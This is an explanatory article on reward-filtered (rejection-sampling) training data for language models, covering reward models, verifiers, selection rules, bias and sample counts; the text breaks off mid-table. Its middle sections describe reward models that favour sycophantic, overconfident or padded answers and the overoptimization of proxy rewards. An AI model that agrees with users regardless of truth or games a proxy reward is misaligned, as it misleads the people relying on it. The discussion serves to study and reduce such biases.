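# How reward-model quality and the number of samples per prompt limit reward-filtered training data

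## What is reward-filtered training data, and how is it made?

Reward-filtered training data is text written by a language model and selected for further training using an automatic score. A developer collects prompts, has a model write several answers to each, scores every answer, discards the low-scoring ones and trains on the rest. The answers are called completions, and the model that writes them is the source policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions). The score comes either from a reward model, a second neural network that has learned to predict which completions people prefer, or from a verifier, a filter that returns only pass or fail.

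The appeal of reward-filtered data is largely practical, since human-written examples are expensive and a model can generate its own. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) also point out in *RAFT* that generating, scoring and training can run as separate jobs with one model in memory at a time, whereas PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm of that period, had to keep four in memory at once. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after their initial pretraining, describes the method as one of the most widely used in its area but also one of the least documented, with no canonical implementation.

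### From prompts to a filtered set

The prompts most often come from the data already used to train the model to follow instructions. Reusing all of them is the simplest choice, though Lambert warns that it can cause some overfitting. The source policy then writes N completions for each prompt. The completions differ because the model samples each token at random from its predicted probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how random that sampling is. At temperature 1 the model uses those probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens more strongly. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the common range.

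Sampling temperature affects both the reward of the selected completions and the variety of the trained model's text. With eight completions per prompt, Dong and colleagues found that the average reward of the best completion from their starting model fell from 3.41 at temperature 0.7 to 2.48 at temperature 1.0. But the model they trained at 1.0 produced the most varied text of the three they compared. They advised using the highest temperature at which the output stays reasonable, and drawing more completions to make up for the lost reward.

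Next comes scoring, which fills a table with one row per prompt and one column per draw, and then selection, which keeps some cells of the table and drops the others. The surviving prompt and completion pairs form the filtered set. Fine-tuning on it uses the same loss as any supervised training on example answers. For a prompt x and a kept completion y with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, the loss is

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

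where π is the probability that the model in training gives to each token. Minimising this sum makes the kept completions more likely. Once a completion is in the filtered set its score plays no further part: a narrow winner counts as much as a clear one, and the rejected completions teach the model nothing.

A developer may stop after one round or sample again from the improved model and repeat the process. The model trained on the data can also differ from the one that generated it. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents that act in the physical world, generated reasoning with a policy already trained by reinforcement learning, filtered it, and then trained on it, starting again from the clean pretraining checkpoint.

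### Reward models and verifiers

To train a reward model, developers collect comparisons. A person, or another model, sees two completions to the same prompt and marks the better one. The standard way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every completion has a hidden strength and that the stronger one wins more often, though not always. If the reward model gives completions a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted chance that a judge prefers a is

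P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a lead of 1 adds about 0.31 to the loss, and the same pair ranked the wrong way round adds 1.31.

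The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the internal state at the last token into a single number. Dong and colleagues built theirs from a 3-billion-parameter language model, using about 112,000 comparisons from a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. It scored the human-preferred response higher in roughly three quarters of the held-out comparisons.

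A verifier requires a task with a checkable result, but no comparisons. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) uses counting problems that each have one integer as the answer. The program looks for the last integer on the answer line, or elsewhere in the text if there is none, and passes the completion only on an exact match. A completion that reaches the length limit fails automatically. For software tasks, the verifier is a set of tests. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) describes the standard practice for coding agents as discarding every run whose final patch does not pass the tests. On hard tasks, a large share of runs fail, and some of those are partly correct, so a pass-or-fail filter also discards usable work.

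A language model used as a judge has features of both kinds of scorer, because it returns a verdict as a verifier does but can be wrong in the ways a reward model can. In *EvolveSearch*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a web-search agent with a judge model that decided whether each answer was correct. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that rates non-reasoning examples for helpfulness and safety, after which the developers drop those with low scores.

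### Selection rules

Suppose a reward model has scored four completions to each of three prompts. The numbers are invented.

| | Completion 1 | Completion 2 | Completion 3 | Completion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Prompt B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Prompt C | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Best-of-N selection takes the top scorer in each row: A2, B3 and C4. This keeps every prompt in the data, even prompt C, whose best completion scores below the worst one for prompt A. Taking the three highest scores in the whole table instead gives A2, A4 and A1, all from prompt A. A fixed threshold of 1.0 keeps all four completions for A, two for B (B3 and B4) and none for C. With a threshold, the size of the filtered set depends on the scores, whereas the other two rules fix it in advance.

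The right rule depends on whether a score of 2.1 for prompt A means a better answer than a score of 0.4 for prompt C. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't guarantee this, because it uses only the difference between two scores. If we add 3 to every score in row C, the predicted preferences within that row don't change, so the scores fit the training comparisons equally well. Best-of-N selection still picks C4, but the top three completions in the whole table become C4, A2 and C1, and the threshold keeps ten completions instead of six.

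*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) states formally that Bradley-Terry training leaves a constant for each prompt undetermined. Dong and colleagues ranked completions only against others for the same prompt because they considered comparison across prompts "meaningless" for reward models of this type. They acknowledged that ranking the whole batch together would make better use of the samples when scores share a scale across prompts.

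That conclusion is slightly too strong as a general rule. A trained network's constants are not random, and its scores may carry some information across prompts even though the loss did not require it. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models for this kind of selection. One of its tests pairs a generic reply with every prompt and measures how closely that reply's reward follows the average reward of the real completions, which indicates how much of a score comes from the prompt alone.

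Developers can also change how the reward model is trained. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the theory does not restrict comparisons to completions of the same prompt. Comparisons between prompts would put their scores on a common scale. *WildReward* (2026) instead fits graded feedback on one global scale. It notes that the usual benchmarks test only local, pairwise ranking, so a good benchmark result is not evidence that a threshold will work.

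Verifiers avoid the problem of scale because a pass means the same thing for every prompt, but keeping every completion that passes weights the data towards what the model could already do. Chaudhry drew 192 completions for each of 100 prompts, 34 of which were classed as hard because the source policy had answered them correctly at most once in eight tries. After deduplication, 7,961 correct completions remained, of which only 595 (about 7.5%) answered hard prompts.

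A verifier also cannot rank the completions that pass. Recipes that keep only one completion per prompt need a second criterion, which can be fairly arbitrary. For example, Zhang and colleagues keep the completion that used the search tool most often.

Rules that combine picking the best candidate with a threshold are also common. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, score a piece of reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the item the user chose next, compared with a prediction from the user's history alone. They keep the best candidate for each history, and only if its score is positive. The history-only prediction is the same for all candidates for a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. It serves to set the threshold, because a score above zero means that the reasoning improved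 on the prediction from history alone.

### Where the name comes from

Most of the literature calls this procedure rejection sampling, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning when training follows. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) credits the general idea to John von Neumann in 1951. In statistics, rejection sampling draws from a distribution f that is hard to sample directly. It samples y from an easier distribution g and accepts it with probability f(y) / (c·g(y)), where c is a constant chosen so that f(y) never exceeds c·g(y). The accepted samples follow f exactly.

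Lambert compares the process to rejection sampling in statistics. The target distribution is that of high-quality completions, the current model generates the samples, and the reward model determines which ones to accept. The analogy is loose because nobody specifies the target distribution mathematically. Also, statistical rejection sampling accepts each sample with some probability, whereas this process always keeps the top-scoring completion, so whether a completion is kept depends on the others in its group.

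The name "rejection sampling" fits much better when a verifier does the filtering. Accepting every completion that passes and rejecting every one that fails is rejection sampling in the statistical sense, and its target is the source policy's own distribution restricted to completions that pass. For a given prompt, the accepted completions therefore have the same distribution whether N is 4 or 400. A larger N yields more examples and reaches more of the hard prompts, but it doesn't make the filter any stricter, whereas it does under best-of-N selection with a reward model.

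### RAFT and the recipes of 2025 and 2026

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) is a clear early example of the whole loop. In each round, the current model writes N completions for each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring completion for each prompt goes into the filtered set. The current model then trains on that set. The rounds continue until the reward stops rising. Dong and colleagues ran this on LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, with batches of 2,048 prompts, N of 8, 16 or 32, and two passes over the filtered set in each round.

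Recent recipes vary far more widely in the number of samples per prompt. At the low end, *LightReasoner* (2025) draws one completion per problem from a set of grade-school mathematics and keeps it if the answer is right, which leaves between 4,000 and 7,000 problems depending on the model. *Aryabhata* (2025), which presents a model for the mathematics section of India's engineering entrance exam, draws four per question and ends with about 350,000 correct solutions to around 100,000 questions. It trains on the questions in order of difficulty, starting with those that the source policy answered correctly all four times. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) reports eight draws per prompt on a recommendation task.

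| Recipe | N | What enters the filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| *LightReasoner* | 1 | the completion, if correct |
| *Aryabhata* | 4 | every correct completion |
| *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* | 8 | the first completion that passes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 | at most one high-reward completion per question |
| Chaudhry | 192 | every correct completion, without duplicates |

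Lambert reports that successful implementations sample 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt, and three of the five recipes in the table use fewer. All five check correctness in some way, so a small N leaves them with fewer examples and fewer hard prompts but does not lower the standard a completion has to meet. Several of the five are baselines in experiments on other methods, so they are weak evidence of what large laboratories run.

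### KL divergence

Selection changes the distribution of completions that the model learns from, and the usual measure of that change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a completion from the new distribution q, ask how much more probable it is under q than under the old distribution p, and take the logarithm of that ratio. The average over many completions from q is the KL divergence:

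KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) ).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a source policy answers a prompt well with probability 0.2 and badly with probability 0.8, and filtering changes these shares to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the source is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8), or 0.659 − 0.277, which is about 0.38 nats. A perfect filter would leave only good answers and raise the divergence to ln(1/0.2), about 1.61 nats. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping them in the first example gives about 0.33 nats.

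Dong and colleagues chose this order so that a penalty on the divergence would discourage the new model from producing completions to which the original model gives almost no probability. The ratio becomes very large for those completions. RAFT can apply this penalty by subtracting a multiple of the log-ratio from each score before ranking.

Filtering on its own can never reach that extreme, because it only reweights completions the source policy already produces. The source policy is therefore one of three limits on the quality of the data. The second is the score. If it doesn't separate good completions from bad ones, selection is effectively random, so Lambert suggests comparing every reward-selected set with a random selection of the same size. The third is the number of samples per prompt. If the source policy produces a good answer once in fifty attempts, only about 15% of groups of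 eight will contain one, however accurate the score.

Drawing more completions per prompt can make up for the rarity of correct ones, up to a point. Chaudhry drew 192 per prompt, and 5 of the 100 prompts still had no correct completion. Dong and colleagues showed the source policy's influence most clearly by changing it while keeping the learner fixed. Their learner, the small open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, began with a mean reward of −1.23. It reached 0.21 after training on its own filtered completions and 0.74 after training on those of LLaMA-7B.

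## Why is a filtered dataset only as good as its reward model?

The filter selects completions only by their scores, so it treats two completions to the same prompt alike if they score equally, however much they differ in quality. Filtering with a mediocre reward model can still produce data better than the source policy's average output, because average quality rises whenever better completions tend to score higher. The size of the improvement depends on how strong that tendency is.

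### A normal model of selection

Suppose that, among the source policy's completions to one prompt, score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A completion with score s then has an expected quality of r·s. Under best-of-N selection, the winner's expected score is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, written m(N) here. The selected completion therefore beats the source policy's average by

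gain = r · m(N)

standard deviations of true quality. For N = 16, m(N) is about 1.77.

Developers rarely report r. They usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the better completion the higher score. The normal model links the two. For two completions drawn at random, the difference in score and the difference in quality are again jointly normal with correlation r, and the reward model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. The probability of that is

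accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, and so r = sin(π · (accuracy − 1/2)).

| Pairwise accuracy | r | Gain at N = 4 | Gain at N = 16 | Gain at N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 2.09 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

Filtering with a 75% accurate reward model gains 1.25 standard deviations with 16 samples per prompt. Dong and colleagues reported roughly that accuracy for their model. A 65% model needs about 200 samples to match that gain, and a 60% model needs more than 20,000.

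The average reward of the filtered set does not reflect any of this. At N = 16, the selected completions' average score rises by 1.77 standard deviations of the reward score in every row of the table, because selection takes the highest scores regardless of how well they reflect quality. A developer who tracks only the mean reward therefore sees the same improvement with a 60% reward model as with an 85% one.

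Label errors complicate the conversion. If human labels are right 85% of the time and their errors are independent of the reward model's, a measured agreement of 75% implies a true accuracy of about 86%. But people and reward models both tend to err on pairs of responses that are close in quality, so the true figure is lower. A reward model that has learned the labellers' biases will also match their biased labels, which raises measured agreement without raising true accuracy.

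Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the same situation in terms of noise. In their simplest model the score equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and the expected true reward rises with the score at the rate

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This fraction is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality, and it equals r². At 75% accuracy it is one half, so each point that selection adds to the score adds half a point of true reward. At 65% it is about one fifth. Gao and colleagues point out that if this kind of noise were the only error, true reward could never fall as the score rises. In their experiments it did fall, so either the noise violated the statistical model's assumptions or the reward models had errors of another kind.

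Their experiments also show that a usable r requires enough distinct comparisons. They trained reward models of many sizes on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality. When M was below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data. Four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score over a single pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

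The correlation r also depends on the source policy. If a reward model has 75% accuracy and the spread of quality among the completions halves while the model's noise stays the same, r drops from 0.71 to 0.45 and accuracy drops to 65%. The gain at N = 16 shrinks by more than two thirds in absolute terms, because both the correlation and the spread it multiplies are smaller. A source policy with more uniform output therefore needs a more accurate reward model to get the same gain.

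### Random error and systematic bias

The normal model combines everything in the score other than quality into one term. Part of that term may be random, and part may be a consistent preference for a feature such as length. Pairwise accuracy does not distinguish the two, but they can affect the filtered data very differently.

Suppose completions average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, and length is unrelated to quality. The next table compares three hypothetical scores at N = 16. The second weights quality and length equally and has no noise. The third correlates at 0.3 with quality and 0.9 with length.

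| Score | Pairwise accuracy | Quality gain | Average length selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality plus random noise | 75% | 1.25 | 200 words |
| Quality plus length | 75% | 1.25 | 275 words |
| Mostly length | 60% | 0.53 | 295 words |

The "mostly length" score selects completions that are almost 50% longer but only modestly better. If length and quality instead had a correlation of −0.4, the same weights would give the score a slightly negative correlation with quality, and picking a completion at random would work better than using the filter.

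Bias in the reward model does more damage in training than random errors do. Random errors favour different things on different prompts, so they tend to average out over a large filtered set. A preference for longer responses, however, pushes the same way on every prompt, and the model being trained can learn it as easily as it learns quality. Adding prompts therefore reduces the effect of random errors but not of bias.

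### Length, hedging and sycophancy

Length bias often begins with the labels. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously take a longer answer for a more thorough one, and reward models then learn the association. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) measures accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. One reward model in its comparison, which already had a length penalty, was about 70% accurate overall, but it ranked about 80% of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer and only 59% when it was shorter.

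Reward models can also be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a concise right answer (171 words on average) and a padded version of the right answer (477 words on average). A reward model with no length bias would prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often in both versions. An older model performed at chance when the right answer was concise but strongly preferred the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalised padding so much that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. A filter built on one of these newer models could discard correct solutions because they were thorough.

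Fein and colleagues also found that reward models are biased against answers that express uncertainty. When they put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Among wrong answers, all five models scored the confident version higher than the hedged one. Data selected with these scores would contain too few hedged answers, even where a hedge is appropriate.

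Sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right, is harder to remove because people reward it. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers found that agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive features of human preference in Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. Written rules may not be enough to prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model built from interpretable criteria and fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a language model that judged responses using a constitution. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward model gave it a positive weight. Because the criteria are separate, a developer can at least see the problem and could forbid a positive weight on sycophancy.

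*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a measurement that works for any reward model. The reward model scores two completions of a prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the mistake. If the agreeing completion scores higher, the paper's framework predicts that stronger selection on reward will produce more agreement.

Some of these biases can be reduced without retraining the reward model. Fein and colleagues average the model's internal states over verbose answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and remove the resulting direction from the internal state before the model computes its score. This reduced the biases involving length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, but did little to reduce sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular language models. So a developer can probably correct for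 length shortly before filtering, but has to deal with sycophancy earlier, in the comparisons used to train the reward model, or with a separate check.

### The purity of a verified set

For a verifier, the quantity to watch is purity, the share of accepted completions that are truly good. Let p be the share of the source policy's completions to a prompt that are right, t the chance that a right completion passes, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. Then a share p·t of all completions is right and accepted, a share (1 − p)·f is wrong and accepted, and

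purity = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

If a verifier accepts a fraction t of right completions and a fraction f of wrong ones, filtering multiplies the odds that a completion is right by t/f. With t at 95% and f at 5%, that factor is 19. If half of the completions are right before filtering, the odds go from 1:1 to 19:1, so 95% of the accepted completions are right. If one in ten is right, the odds go from 1:9 to 19:9, or 68%. If one in a hundred is right, they go from 1:99 to 19:99, or only 16%.

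On hard prompts, purity depends far more on the false acceptance rate, f, than on the true acceptance rate, t. In the one-in-a-hundred case, raising t to 100% increases purity only from 16% to 17%. Cutting f to 0.5% instead increases it to 66%, and reaching 95% would require an f of about 1 in 2,000.

A filtered set can hide this problem because most of its completions come from easy prompts. Suppose 50% of completions are right on each of 90 easy prompts and 1% are right on each of 10 hard ones, and we draw 100 completions per prompt. The verifier accepts about 4,500 completions from the easy prompts and 59 from the hard ones. The whole set has a purity of 94%, but five sixths of the accepted completions for the hard prompts are wrong, and the source policy most needs good examples on those prompts. The acceptance rate on the hard prompts is a warning sign, because at 5.9% it is barely above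 the 5% that would pass if every completion were wrong.

Real verifiers can be much worse than this example. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. Even at the 35% rate, a judge that accepts 95% of right answers would produce a dataset that is 73% correct when half the completions are right and 23% correct when one in ten is.

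Checkers based on fixed rules tend to make the opposite error, rejecting correct responses. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the responses that such a checker rejected were correct. The checker typically rejected them because the answer had an unexpected format. These false rejections barely reduce the filtered set's purity, but they waste samples and narrow the set's range of formats.

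The formula assumes that errors are independent of one another, and a wrong answer key breaks that assumption. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. When the key is wrong, the verifier accepts completions that reproduce the mistake and rejects correct ones. Purity on that prompt is close to zero, and drawing more samples only adds copies of the same error.

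### Experiments with noisy verifiers

Most controlled experiments on verifier errors study reinforcement learning, so their results apply only partly to filtered data. These studies usually use GRPO, which samples a group of completions for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each completion's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes completions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Rejected completions therefore affect the model, and the model generates new completions at every step.

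Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a simple condition for when learning under noise succeeds. It depends on the difference t − f, known as Youden's index. If the index is positive, the share of wrong completions shrinks towards zero and noise mainly slows the process down. If it is negative, the wrong completions take over. Their training runs on Python programming tasks showed the same change of direction at zero. Filtering has a matching condition, since the formula for purity gives

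purity − p = p · (1 − p) · (t − f) / acceptance rate.

The accepted completions are therefore better than the source policy's average whenever t exceeds f. But the verifier limits how pure the data can be after a single round of filtering, whereas the reinforcement learning in this theory continues until almost no errors remain.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average reward stayed within one percentage point of the clean run's 0.890, and at 30% the loss was about two points. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss remains possible.

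This tolerance comes from the design of the noise. Inverting a whole group exactly reverses its training signal, so with 20% of groups inverted, the expected signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. The researchers also redrew the noise each time a prompt recurred, which lets errors cancel over time. Errors in a filtered dataset don't cancel this way. A pass-or-fail verifier with the same 20% error rates would give a purity of 80% on prompts where half of the completions are correct, and 31% on prompts where one in ten is correct.

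Plesner and colleagues got less reassuring results when they replaced the tests with language-model judges. A model trained with the real tests reached a peak reward of 0.900, compared with 0.871 for one trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 for one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct outputs, but the outputs the smaller judge accepted were less often correct. These are single runs, and each judge assessed a different model's outputs, so the results do not isolate the cause of the difference in peak reward.

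Verifier errors seem to do the most harm when they depend on the text of the completion. Cai and colleagues trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. It always gave the same completion the same verdict. Training lowered the model's average over six benchmarks from 20.3 to 17.6. Youden's index was positive for both formats (0.75 and 0.35), so the theory with fixed error rates would have predicted slow improvement. When Cai and colleagues adjusted the training signal for the estimated error rates, the average rose to between 31 and 32.

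Zhu and Kang found that wrong answer keys, another error that persists throughout training, do more harm than earlier work had suggested. In the data behind one claim that models learn almost as well from incorrect answers as from correct ones, at least 16% of the supposedly incorrect answers were right. After Zhu and Kang removed these, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on incorrect answers scored 8% to 10% below one trained on clean data. With 10% of the answers wrong, the gap was only 1.5%. On database queries, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

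These results are less contradictory than the titles suggest. Errors that change from one encounter to the next harm a model much less than errors that repeat. The errors in a filtered set repeat, because a developer scores it once and then trains on the same false positives in every pass. False rejections are the exception, because filtering only leaves out the right answers it rejects, while reinforcement learning pushes the model away from them.

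### How to tell whether a reward model is good enough

Best-of-N selection depends on the reward model's accuracy on pairs of completions that the source policy wrote for the same prompt. Public benchmarks instead measure accuracy on a standardised set of completions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most with one good completion and three bad ones. A reward model succeeds if it scores the good one highest, so random guessing would score about 25%. The best model in the published ranking averaged 84.1%, but only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. Another model averaged 76.7% overall and 37.2% on those prompts. A developer who filters instruction-following data should check the score for that domain before the average.

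Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 completions on seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. This best-of-N selection is the same operation as filtering, so the result is good evidence that the benchmark also predicts how well a reward model filters. *RM-Bench* (2024) likewise found that reward models with higher scores on its own benchmark produced larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics.

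A correlation across 113 models of very different quality mostly shows that the benchmark separates good models from bad ones, and it may be weak evidence about the order of the best few. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between its own ranking and best-of-N results, and 0.09 for each of the two benchmarks it compares itself with. RewardBench 2 also takes its completions from 20 different models and produces some of the bad ones by deliberately prompting for errors. Quality probably varies more among these completions than among those from one source policy, and the earlier calculation shows how much accuracy can drop when quality varies less. The reward model at the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking was also among the five that Fein and colleagues found to be biased.

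Benchmarks predict the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained models with PPO using 17 reward models, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Reward models derived from a different base model from the one being trained often did not help at all, even when their scores were high. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with performance after reinforcement learning.

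Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a theoretical reason for part of this gap. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every completion correctly is the best possible one for it. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO also depend on the distances between scores. Consider four completions, equally likely and listed from worst to best:

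| | Worst | Second | Third | Best | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.00000125 |
| Reward model B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.125 |

Reward model A ranks all six pairs correctly, and B gets one wrong. For filtering, A is at least as good as B for every N. But Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy-gradient method needs to increase the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the score variance raised to the power −1/3. That minimum is about 46 times larger for A than for B. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

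Multiplying all scores by a constant greater than 1 would increase their variance, so Razin and colleagues normalise the rewards in their experiments before comparing them. Even after normalisation, a reward model can still barely separate the completions the policy is likely to write while spreading its scores widely over others. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another. Best-of-N filtering avoids this problem because it keeps the highest-scoring completion regardless of how far ahead its score is.

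A reward model that selects better completions may not produce a measurably better model after training. *reWordBench* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one trained to score altered versions of an input consistently. In best-of-N selection, a language-model judge preferred the completion chosen by the more robust reward model in 57% to 58% of pairs, counting only those of almost equal length. After RAFT training with each reward model, the judge preferred the output of the model trained with the more robust one in 52% of pairs. Each percentage is based on 100 to 250 pairs, too few to distinguish 52% from an even split.

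The most direct test is to have careful graders assess, say, 200 selected completions and 200 random ones for the same prompts, without telling them which is which. Dividing the difference in quality by m(N) estimates r for this source policy and these prompts. If the selected completions at N = 16 are 0.8 standard deviations better, r is about 0.45, regardless of the benchmark score. With samples of this size, the standard error is roughly 0.06.

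For verified data, the sample should include enough hard prompts, because false positives concentrate there. Very small samples can be misleading. Zhu and Kang found that 8 of the first 20 examples they inspected (40%) were mislabelled, but their full procedure removed only 16.4% of the dataset. They later checked 100 of their language-model judge's decisions and found no errors, which was enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate was at most 3%.

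Relabelling misses any bias that the graders share with the reward model, so the developer should also compare selected and random completions on length and on how often they hedge or agree with the user. *BiasReducer* (2026) compares reward models by having each one choose from the same pool of completions, so any difference between the selections comes from the scores. The evaluation records the judged quality of each model's choices, their average word count and the share that are unnecessarily verbose.

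## What does drawing more samples per prompt buy?

Even a reward model that ranks completions perfectly can select a good one only if one was sampled. With such a model, drawing more completions per prompt makes it more likely that at least one is good, raises the quality of the best one, and produces more distinct good completions. All of these benefits grow more slowly than the compute used for sampling, which is proportional to the number of completions, N.

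### The chance of at least one good completion

Let p be the chance that a single completion to a prompt is good. If the draws are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is the coverage, which much of the literature calls pass@k:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| p | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
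| 20% | 59% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% | 2,995 |

For small p, the number of draws needed for 95% coverage is close to 3/p. Chaudhry's 192 draws per prompt produced no correct completion on 5 of the 100 prompts, but by the same rule, p could still be as high as about 1.5% on any of them. A developer therefore can't tell from these failures whether the source policy can never answer a prompt or answers it once in a few hundred tries.

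It seems safe to assume that draws for a single prompt are independent. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) compared five runs of 256 draws per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. A problem's success rate varied between runs almost exactly as much as it would if the draws were independent.

The formula overestimates coverage if a developer applies it to the average p of a whole prompt set. If one prompt has p = 50% and another has p = 0.1%, their average is about 25%, for which the formula gives 99% coverage at N = 16. The true coverage is almost 100% for the first prompt and 1.6% for the second, an average of 51%. Bay and Yearick's data show the same gap. The model answered about 27% of single attempts correctly, so the formula would give 99% coverage after 16 draws. The model had solved only 88% of the problems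 even after 256 draws.

How quickly coverage rises depends on how many very hard prompts the prompt set contains. After N draws, the unsolved prompts are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α − 1) for some positive α, the share of prompts with p below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α), and the share left unsolved after N draws shrinks at the same rate. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this power law in full. Halving the unsolved share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many draws, which is 4 times as many for α = 0.5 and 16 times as many for α = 0.25. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also works out the favourable case, in which very hard prompts are exponentially rare and the unsolved share falls faster than any power of N.

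### Measured coverage

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem. The models it tested are now old, so the absolute coverage levels matter less than how coverage grows with the number of samples.

| Source policy | Task | Few draws | Many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH (competition mathematics) | 82.9% at N = 100 | 98.4% at N = 10,000 |
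| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% at N = 1 | 57% at N = 10,000 |
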